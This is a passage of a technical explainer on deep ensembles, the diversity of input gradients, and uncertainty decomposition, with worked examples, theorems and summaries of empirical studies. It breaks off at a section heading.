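# Input-gradient diversity in deep ensembles, functional diversity and epistemic uncertainty

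## Deep ensembles, input gradients and epistemic uncertainty

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks, called members, trained separately on the same data. The average is usually more accurate than a single network's prediction. An ensemble also shows how much its members differ on a given input. Many researchers interpret a large difference as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that remains because the training data did not determine the answer.

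Even when ensemble members give the same answers, a small change in the input may affect their outputs differently. A network's input gradient describes this effect. Since 2018 several groups have trained members to have different input gradients, partly in the hope that they will also predict differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Training and averaging

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into one number per class. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine how it does so. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of each training example's correct label.

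*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble method. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the whole training set, in its own random order. The default is five networks. Bagging, an older method that gives each member a random resample of the data, made the results worse in their experiments. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks tend to do better with more data. The deep ensemble method does nothing deliberate to make the members differ, so any differences come from the starting weights and the order of the data.

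The raw outputs of a classifier's last layer are its logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 1.6 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.17. The log-probability of a class is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.18 for the first class here. It is 0 when the network gives the class a probability of 1, and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

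For an ensemble of $M$ members, the final prediction is the plain average of their probabilities:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

The ensemble averages probabilities rather than logits, which changes the prediction. If two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 to a class, the ensemble predicts 0.745, while averaging the logits and then applying softmax would give about 0.91.

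Ten years on, deep ensembles are still the usual point of comparison. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call them the gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. They add that training and running $M$ members takes $M$ times as much compute as a single model, and that the advantage over other methods narrows once the individual members have well-calibrated probabilities.

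### Input gradients

An input gradient consists of the derivatives of one network output with respect to each input feature, with the weights held fixed. Training instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so its input gradient contains 3,072 numbers.

A network with two input features and two hidden units is enough to show the idea. Let its logit for some class be

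$$z(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

At the input (0.6, 0.2), both terms are positive, the logit is 1.6 and the input gradient is (3, −1). Increasing the first feature by 0.01 raises the logit to 1.63, while increasing only the second by 0.01 lowers it to 1.59. At (0.2, 0.6), the first term is zero and the gradient is (1, 1). An input gradient therefore describes how a network behaves near one input, and it may be quite different at other inputs.

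The gradient also depends on whether the output is a logit or a log-probability. If the logit of the only other class stays at 0, the gradient of the log-probability at (0.6, 0.2) is about (0.50, −0.17), which has the same direction as the logit's gradient, (3, −1), and a sixth of its length. It shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. If the other logit also varies with the input, the two gradients can differ in direction too. Papers do not always distinguish between the two outputs. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, introduced FoRDE, the first-order repulsive deep ensemble, whose training pushes members towards different input gradients. They define the output as a logit when they set up the method, but treat it as a log-probability when they explain why they rescale the gradients to equal length.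 Both times they use only the correct class's output. They compare members' gradients by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the gradients and ignores their lengths.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

When an ensemble's averaged prediction is 50% for each of two classes, every member may predict 50–50, or half the members may be nearly sure of one class and half of the other. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the first case to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. The second case is like doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

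Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when an image is so blurred that it could show either of two objects. More training examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right function, and more data can reduce it. In an ensemble, the spread of each member's predicted probabilities estimates the aleatoric part, and the differences between members' predictions estimate the epistemic part.

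The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what information the model has. In an example from Heiss and colleagues, a model predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with identical features have different outcomes, so the problem looks noisy. Adding location to the model's inputs explains much of that noise. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

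The usual way to put numbers on the two parts uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the entropy of a prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic term. For an ensemble, the split is

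$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the ensemble mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes this decomposition as the most widely used. However, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether mutual information is an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

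Three ensembles of two members show how it behaves. All values are in nats.

| Members' predictions | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

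The averaged prediction is the same in every row. The members favour opposite classes in the top two rows, but the mutual information is large only in the row where each member is confident. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) give an equivalent formula that shows the connection with disagreement. The mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between each member's prediction and the averaged one.

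The term "mutual information" comes from information theory. If one picks a member at random and draws a label from its predicted probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction is the uncertainty about the label before learning which member was picked, and the average entropy of the members is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the original Bayesian version, the weights are random, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing them. A deep ensemble replaces the full range of plausible weights with a handful of trained networks, so the mutual information of $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$ for any input. This limit is 0.69 nats for two members and 2.30 for ten.

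Depeweg and colleagues tested the decomposition on a toy problem with a Bayesian neural network. They drew 750 training points, mostly in three clusters along a line, with noise that varied with the input. The mutual information was high where training points were scarce, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be. The total entropy did not pick out those regions, because noise raised it elsewhere. However, the problem had only one input feature, while an image has thousands.

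### What it means for members to differ

Functional diversity is how much the members' outputs differ on a specified set of inputs. Members that fit the training images closely will hardly differ on those images, but they may differ a great deal on images of objects that were not in the training data. Comparing the diversity of two ensembles therefore makes little sense without specifying the inputs.

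One can measure functional diversity by counting how often two ensemble members choose different classes, or by computing the variance of their probabilities. Trinh and colleagues use the ensemble mutual information. They computed it for members trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, or nearly the same one. Swapping the two hidden units of the small network above, together with their connections, reorders its weights but leaves every output unchanged. In BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive relative of the deep ensemble, members share most of their weights and each adds a small adjustment of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these members are nearly identical as functions, despite their distinct parameters.

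Features, the values in a network's hidden layers, can also differ without affecting the output, since the last layer can compensate. Input gradients are closer to the function because they depend only on how the network's outputs change with the input. However, they do not fully determine the outputs, since adding a constant to a logit changes the prediction but not the logit's input gradient.

### Shifted data and the usual scores

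Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. A dirty camera lens causes one, as does a new hospital scanner. Experiments need a shift that other groups can reproduce, so researchers usually test image classifiers on a set of artificially corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 types of image corruption in four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. They added one more type per category for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), for a total of 19. Each type has five levels of severity, from barely visible to severe. They discourage training on the corruptions because it would make the test too easy.

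CIFAR-10-C applies this treatment to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), stores each corruption type in a file that runs from severity 1 to 5, so the 19 types total 950,000 images. CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100. Trinh and colleagues average their results over all 19 types and 5 severities, so their figures are not directly comparable with averages over the 15 main types.

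A corrupted picture of a frog still shows a frog, so one can check whether the prediction is right. If an image belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on, no available label is correct, and one can only check whether the uncertainty is high. Xia and Bouganis ran such a test by giving frames from colonoscopy videos to networks trained on everyday photographs.

Besides accuracy, papers in this literature often report negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label contributes 0.11 to the average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model scores best on average by giving the true probabilities. Averaging the members' predictions can lower NLL and never raises it above the members'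 average NLL. For example, if two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs average 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.06. The result depends on the choice of bins (Trinh and colleagues use 15), and a model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that gives every CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.1 for each class has an ECE of zero but can't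 distinguish between the classes.

Trinh and colleagues trained a plain deep ensemble of ten networks that reached 96.3% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test images and 78.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Its NLL rose from 0.117 to 0.78, and its ECE from 0.005 to 0.08.

Accuracy, NLL and ECE depend only on the averaged prediction, so the three ensembles in the table above would receive identical scores on any label, although their mutual information ranges from 0 to 0.37 nats. A better NLL under shift is useful in itself, but it cannot establish that disagreement among an ensemble's members is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty.

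### The argument for different gradients

The argument for input-gradient diversity has two steps, and either could fail while the other holds. First, if ensemble members have different input gradients at the training inputs, their predictions should diverge as inputs move away from the training data. Second, if their predictions diverge there, their disagreement should be a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty, high where the data don't determine the answer and low where they do.

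Trinh and colleagues offer some direct evidence. On CIFAR-100-C, their FoRDE ensembles had larger gradient distances and higher mutual information than plain deep ensembles at every corruption severity. They cautiously conclude that there "could be a connection" between gradient diversity and functional diversity. But they use mutual information to measure functional diversity, and the same quantity is also called epistemic uncertainty. The comparison can therefore help show whether members with different gradients disagree more, but not whether they disagree on the right inputs. An ensemble whose members contradicted one another on every image, clean or corrupted, would also have high mutual information.

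## Why members that agree can respond differently to small input changes

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same examples and usually reach nearly the same accuracy. Whether they must also react to small input changes in nearly the same way depends on how far their agreement extends across the input space.

### Three grades of agreement

Two members agree on labels if they choose the same class for each input. Label agreement constrains the gradients very little, because a label depends only on which output is largest. One member may give the chosen class a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.99, and these probabilities may rise and fall in different regions of input space.

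Equal outputs at the training points are a stricter form of agreement than equal labels, but they don't determine the derivatives there. A derivative describes how an output changes between an input and its close neighbours, which a finite set of training points does not include. For example, two curves can cross at a point and have different slopes there.

Agreement throughout a region means that the outputs are equal at every input within some small distance, in every direction. The gradient depends on exactly these nearby outputs, so here the members must have the same gradient. (If the outputs are probabilities, this holds for the gradients of the log-probabilities. The logits can still differ, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.)

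The outputs must also match exactly to guarantee equal gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function of one variable changes its value by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 1. Separately trained networks never match exactly over a region, so their gradients can differ substantially even where their outputs agree closely.

Real data often lie near a line or a curved surface in the input space. If two members give the same output everywhere on that line or surface, their gradients have the same component along it, but their components perpendicular to it can differ.

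### A two-feature example

Suppose every training input is either (1, 1), labeled positive, or (−1, −1), labeled negative. Member A uses the first feature as its score, and member B uses the second. A positive score means the positive class. A softmax converts the score to a probability, with the other class's logit fixed at 0.

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of the positive class, A and B |
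|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the data | 1 | 1 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| (−1, −1), in the data | −1 | −1 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| (1, −1), new | 1 | −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| (3, 3), new | 3 | 3 | 0.95 and 0.95 |

A and B give the same score on every data point. But A's input gradient is (1, 0) everywhere and B's is (0, 1), so the gradients are orthogonal and their cosine distance is 1, even at the training points. If the first feature increases by 0.1 at (1, 1), A's score rises from 1 to 1.1 while B's stays at 1.

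The two scores differ by $x_1 - x_2$, which is zero along the diagonal. The members therefore disagree at (1, −1) but not at (3, 3), even though (3, 3) is farther from the nearest training input.

Ordinary training can produce both members. Suppose the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gradient descent reduces the squared error between the scores and the targets 1 and −1. The two features are equal in every example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum $w_1 + w_2$ moves to 1, while the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays the same. Weights that start at (0.5, −0.5) end at (1, 0), which is member A, and weights that start at (−0.5, 0.5) end at (0, 1), which is member B. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5).

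*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives the general form of this result for linear regression. When the data lie in a flat subspace, training does not change the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace.

### Matching labels with arbitrary gradients

For label agreement alone, the freedom is almost total. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove this for classifiers with two classes. Let $h$ be a score function whose sign gives the label, and let $g$ be any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a second score function, $\hat h$, with two properties:

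- $\hat h$ gives the same label as $h$ at every input.
- $\hat h$ has the same gradient as $g$ at every input more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from the decision boundary, where the label changes.

Such a function exists for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so the strip around the boundary can be as thin as one likes.

The proof builds $\hat h$ by moving $g$ up or down. Wherever the label is positive, it raises $g$ until the whole function lies above zero, and wherever the label is negative, it lowers $g$ until it lies below zero. With a small constant $c > 0$,

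$$\hat g(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where } h \text{ gives the positive label} \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where } h \text{ gives the negative label} \end{cases}$$

Here $\inf g$ and $\sup g$ are the greatest lower bound and least upper bound of $g$. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so $\hat g$ has the gradient of $g$ inside each region. But $\hat g$ jumps at the decision boundary, and a standard network computes a continuous function. The last step therefore scales the function down to zero near the boundary, where $d(x)$ is the distance to it:

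$$\hat h(x) = \hat g(x)\cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{2d(x)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The scaling factor is never negative, so the labels stay the same.

In one dimension, take $h(x) = x$, $g(x) = \sin x$ and $c = 0.1$. At $x = 4$, the original score is 4 with a slope of 1. The new score is $\sin 4 + 1 + 0.1$, or about 0.34, with a slope of about −0.65. Both classifiers give the positive label, but a small increase in $x$ makes the original classifier more confident and the new one less confident.

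One limitation of the theorem is that its construction preserves labels but not probabilities. At $x = 4$, the original classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.98, while the new one gives it 0.58. If the positive label is correct, the log loss is 0.02 for the original and 0.54 for the new classifier, so training on this loss would penalise the new one much more. This limitation matters less for very confident networks, because a large $c$ makes the new classifier similarly confident. With $c = 10$, it gives its chosen class a probability above 0.9999 everywhere outside the strip, but it still can't reproduce intermediate probabilities.

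Second, the theorem shows that a function exists, not that training would find it.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show that classifiers can agree on probabilities as well as labels and still have different input gradients. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$ dimensions. They prove that, for any classifier and any choice of target gradients, a second classifier exists with the same outputs at every point of the surface and gradients close to the target. After suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the gradients and the target is at most $d/D$, which is small when the surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space.

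The simplest case in Anders and colleagues' paper is a loan model that uses gender, income and taxes paid. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The original weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), discriminate heavily by gender. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model changes no applicant's score, but it changes the weights to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The gradient now points almost entirely along income and taxes, at a cosine distance of about 0.96 from the original. Anders and colleagues were modelling a dishonest bank and deliberately trained their networks to be manipulated in this way. Members of a deep ensemble have no such training target, so the practical question is how random starting weights affect the gradient in directions that the data leave unconstrained.

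### Where the freedom comes from

Correlated features are the most familiar cause of these differences. In the loan model, income and taxes carry the same information, so the data cannot determine how much weight each should have. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can reflect each model faithfully, stay stable under retraining and also rank every feature. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed. The paper mostly studied boosted decision trees, and importance scores for a whole dataset rather than input gradients, so the percentage does not apply to deep ensembles. Correlated features create the same ambiguity in deep ensembles, though, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

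Gaps in the training data are another source of these differences. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) uses several two-dimensional datasets with large empty areas between the points. On each of them, two classifiers can agree on all the training data and disagree completely in the empty areas. However, when pairs of small networks were trained from different random weights, their decision boundaries were almost identical. Local independence training (LIT), which penalises similar input gradients, produced clearly different boundaries. Negative correlation learning, which rewards different predictions on the training data, also produced some variation, but only at carefully chosen settings, and it shifted the boundaries among the training points, not in the empty areas. An earlier method, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), also had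 to force the difference. It trains a series of models and penalises each new one for large gradients on the features that earlier models used.

A third source matters most for images, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, like the earlier two-unit example. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, the change does too. The part of the weights outside the subspace never changes, but it still contributes to the input gradient.

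Their Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on this contribution. Let the input space have $d$ dimensions, $\ell$ of them outside the data subspace, and let $k$ of the $m$ hidden units be active at the input. With a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the starting weights, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 features. If the images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those directions and half the units were active, the bound would be about 0.49. Two members draw their starting weights independently, so the parts of their gradients outside the subspace would point in unrelated random directions. In the remaining 2,974 dimensions, the cosine between two such directions typically has a magnitude of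 about 0.02. The members could therefore compute the same function on the subspace while having almost orthogonal gradients outside it.

Real images vary slightly in the remaining directions, which reduces the members' freedom to differ there. In linear regression, any such variation leaves a single best set of weights, so all members would coincide if training ran long enough. But He et al. show that for linear networks, the training time needed to converge along a direction is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance takes about ten thousand times as long, and training usually stops well before that.

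Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, shrinks the part of the gradient outside the subspace. Similarly, in the two-feature example, members that start near (0, 0) all end near (0.5, 0.5). High test accuracy does not ensure that this part of the gradient is small. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) gives a constructed problem on which a classifier with ordinary training makes no test errors but has gradients orthogonal to the data surface for half of the inputs.

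### How much retrained networks differ

Black and colleagues measured the differences on five tables of personal, financial or medical data and two image collections: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer. They trained 500 models for each table and 200 for each image collection, changing only the random starting weights. They then drew models at random and compared their input gradients in pairs at the same test input, using 276 pairs per table and 40 per image collection.

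Top-5 overlap is the share of one model's five most important features that are also in the other model's top five. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the two models order all the features, and is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation. The baseline compares one model's gradients at two different inputs.

| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, two models at the same input | Top-5 overlap, one model at different inputs | Rank correlation, two models at the same input | Rank correlation, one model at different inputs |
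|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.63 | 0.00 | – | – |

The overlap between two models' gradients varies widely by dataset. On Adult, which uses census data to predict income, two models share about four of their top five features. On German Credit, they share between one and two, hardly more than a single model's gradients share for two different applicants.

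However, German Credit is a weak example of agreement. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and at least two of the 24 sampled models gave different labels for 57% of the test inputs, so some of the difference in gradients may come from different predictions. The Seizure dataset of brain-wave recordings is better evidence. Its models were about 97.5% accurate and gave different labels on only 6% of test inputs, yet their top-5 overlap was 0.12. Chance would give about 0.03, as there are 178 features. Each feature is one moment in a recording, so neighbouring features are probably highly correlated.

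Starting from the same network seems to make members' gradients more similar. The tissue-image models all started from one network pretrained on everyday photographs, and the Pearson correlation between their gradients was 0.92. The Fashion-MNIST models had no shared starting point, and their correlation was 0.61. The two groups also differ in architecture and data, so the shared start may not explain the whole difference.

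Black and colleagues also removed a single training example while keeping the random seed fixed. The gradients then differed much less in most cases. The rank correlation rose to 0.59 on German Credit and was above 0.9 on Adult, Warfarin and Taiwanese Credit.

Some experiments find smaller differences. Ross and colleagues measured the squared cosine between the gradients of networks trained from different random weights. It averaged between 0.8 and 1 on five standard tabular datasets, so the gradients were nearly parallel. Their networks had a single hidden layer and were trained with a penalty on large weights, which by Melamed's analysis should suppress the part of the gradient that the data do not constrain. This is a plausible explanation for the smaller differences, but it is untested, and the datasets also differed from those in the other experiments.

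Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate the causes more carefully in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 models per setting on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern (which units training switches off at random) while holding the other two fixed. They compared gradients only between models of similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the input, which removes the problem with German Credit. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap in top features the most. Varying all three at once, as a deep ensemble normally does, had about the same effect as varying the starting weights alone. The three causes differed less on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but they used a different architecture for images, so they could not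 tell whether the data or the network was responsible.

The amount of training data also seems to matter. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the effects of retraining the model and of the random sampling within SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. Retraining generally had the larger effect on small datasets, and sampling had the larger effect on large ones. *Can we Agree?* (2023) likewise found that SHAP explanations from different models converged as the training set grew. Neither study used plain input gradients, but both results fit the idea that more data leave less of the model undetermined.

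Members' gradients can also differ in detail but share a broad pattern. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes, with four random seeds for each variant. The stop with the largest gradient score matched between two seeds only about half the time. The most important family of features matched in 95–99% of cases for one architecture, but in only about 63% for some others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that importance maps for images vary with the seed, but finds that correlations computed from those maps are stable. A large distance between two gradients may therefore reflect a choice between near-duplicate features, such as adjacent pixels, more than a different basis for the prediction.

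Most of these studies compare rankings of features, which do not translate directly into cosine distance. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports cosines between input gradients for networks that estimate motion in short films. Fifty of the networks share a wiring plan copied from the fruit fly's visual system, yet their gradients were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.14 (a cosine distance of 0.86). Gradients were even less similar among conventional image networks of equal size.

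## How input-gradient cosine distance measures the difference

In most of these experiments, the rankings show which features matter most to each network. Cosine distance compares every component of two gradients, including its sign.

Let $g_i(x)$ be the input gradient of member $i$ at the input $x$. The distance between members $i$ and $j$ at that input is

$$d_{ij}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(g_i(x), g_j(x)\big) = 1 - \frac{g_i(x)\cdot g_j(x)}{\|g_i(x)\|\,\|g_j(x)\|}$$

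The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching components and adds the results. $\|\cdot\|$ is a vector's length. If one member's gradient is (3, −1) and another's is (1, 1), the dot product is 2 and the lengths are about 3.16 and 1.41, so the cosine is 0.45 and the distance is 0.55.

Input-gradient diversity is the average over all pairs of members and over $N$ chosen inputs:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}(x_n)$$

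The highest possible average pairwise distance falls as the ensemble grows, because three or more gradients cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 leaves the cosines unchanged, and the squared length of the sum of the $M$ rescaled gradients is $M$ plus twice the sum of the pairwise cosines. This squared length cannot be negative, so the average distance is at most $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two members, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. An average of 1 is therefore close to the maximum for an ensemble of ten.

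The average distance also depends on the inputs. Trinh and colleagues found that the distances in both plain deep ensembles and FoRDE ensembles grew as CIFAR-100 images became more corrupted, so an average measured on clean images does not apply to corrupted ones.

### What the cosine means for small perturbations

Ross and colleagues give the cosine a statistical meaning. Add a small perturbation $\epsilon$ to the input, made of independent Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. To first order, each member's output changes by the dot product of its gradient and the perturbation:

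$$\Delta f_i = f_i(x+\epsilon) - f_i(x) \approx g_i \cdot \epsilon$$

Noise in one feature is unrelated to noise in another, so only matching components contribute to the covariance of two members' changes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta f_i, \Delta f_j) \approx \sigma^2\, g_i\cdot g_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta f_i) \approx \sigma^2 \|g_i\|^2$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels $\sigma$ and leaves the cosine:

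$$\mathrm{Corr}(\Delta f_i, \Delta f_j) \approx \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

In the earlier two-feature example, member A's score is the first feature and member B's is the second. Independent noise in the two features changes the two scores independently, so the correlation between these changes is 0. A third member that averages the features has the gradient (0.5, 0.5). Its cosine with A is 0.71, because noise in the first feature affects both scores, while noise in the second affects only the third member's.

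For tiny perturbations the two changes are jointly Gaussian, and their correlation determines their mutual information:

$$I(\Delta f_i; \Delta f_j) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-\cos^2(g_i,g_j)\right)$$

The mutual information between two members' changes is how much knowing one change reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0.35 nats for A and the averaging member, and zero for A and B. Orthogonal gradients therefore make the two changes statistically independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.

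This quantity is easy to confuse with the ensemble mutual information, which measures disagreement between the members' predicted probabilities. As gradients go from parallel to orthogonal, the mutual information between the changes falls to zero, while the ensemble mutual information on unfamiliar inputs should rise if the argument for gradient diversity is right.

The changes in the two outputs are independent only in the limit of small perturbations. For example, the outputs $x_1$ and $x_2 + x_1^2$ have orthogonal gradients at (0, 0). With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the squared term is about a hundredth the size of $x_2$ and has little effect. With a standard deviation of 1, the two terms are similar in size, and a large change in the first output usually comes with a rise in the second.

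The cosine also has a geometric meaning, which Ross and colleagues used as their starting point. They call two functions locally independent at an input if moving the input in the direction that raises one function fastest leaves the other unchanged. More generally, a short step along one member's gradient raises another member's output by the cosine times the largest rise that a step of that length could produce. The fly-inspired networks that Dhawan tested had an average cosine of 0.14, so a short step along one network's gradient would produce, on average, about 14% of the largest possible rise in another's output.

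### Cosine distance and squared cosine

LIT and several related methods use the squared cosine instead of the cosine distance. Parallel gradients are the least diverse under both measures. Opposite gradients are the most diverse under cosine distance, but the squared cosine treats them the same as parallel ones.

| Cosine | Cosine distance | Squared cosine | Mutual information of the changes (nats) |
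|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | unlimited |

The scores $x_1$ and $2 - x_1$ both equal 1 at $x_1 = 1$, but their gradients are opposite, so their cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The change in one score still determines the change in the other exactly. If dependence is measured by squared cosine similarity, the two scores are as dependent as identical functions, with a value of 1 in both cases.

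Which is preferable depends on the purpose. For gradients of length 1, the expected squared gap that opens between two outputs under small noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta f_i - \Delta f_j)^2\right] \approx 2\sigma^2\, d_{ij}$$

so cosine distance measures how quickly members that agree at an input move apart around it, and opposite gradients are the best case. Squared cosine measures whether the members respond to different things. Two members with opposite gradients respond to the same thing and interpret it in opposite ways.

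Averaging over inputs can also hide dependence between members' gradients. If the cosine is 0.9 at half of the inputs and −0.9 at the other half, the average cosine distance is 1, the same as for members with orthogonal gradients everywhere. The average squared cosine distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.81 in the first and 0 in the second.

The number of input features limits how many members can be nearly orthogonal to one another. Ross and colleagues point out that inputs with $D$ features allow at most $D$ locally independent models. This is a serious limit for a table with eight columns, but not for photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an image may have close to a million input dimensions, which allows a very large number of orthogonal models.

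Ross and colleagues also compared the squared cosine with an older diversity measure, the correlation between members' errors on held-out data. The two were often similar for methods that did not train on the squared cosine. For networks trained from different random weights to predict hospital deaths from intensive-care records, both were about 0.9 with more than a million patient visits and about 0.8 with 1,000. But the match is loose. With negative correlation learning on the 1,000 visits, the error correlation was 0.2 and the squared cosine was 0.6. The comparison is still useful because computing the squared cosine does not require labels.

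### Which output to differentiate

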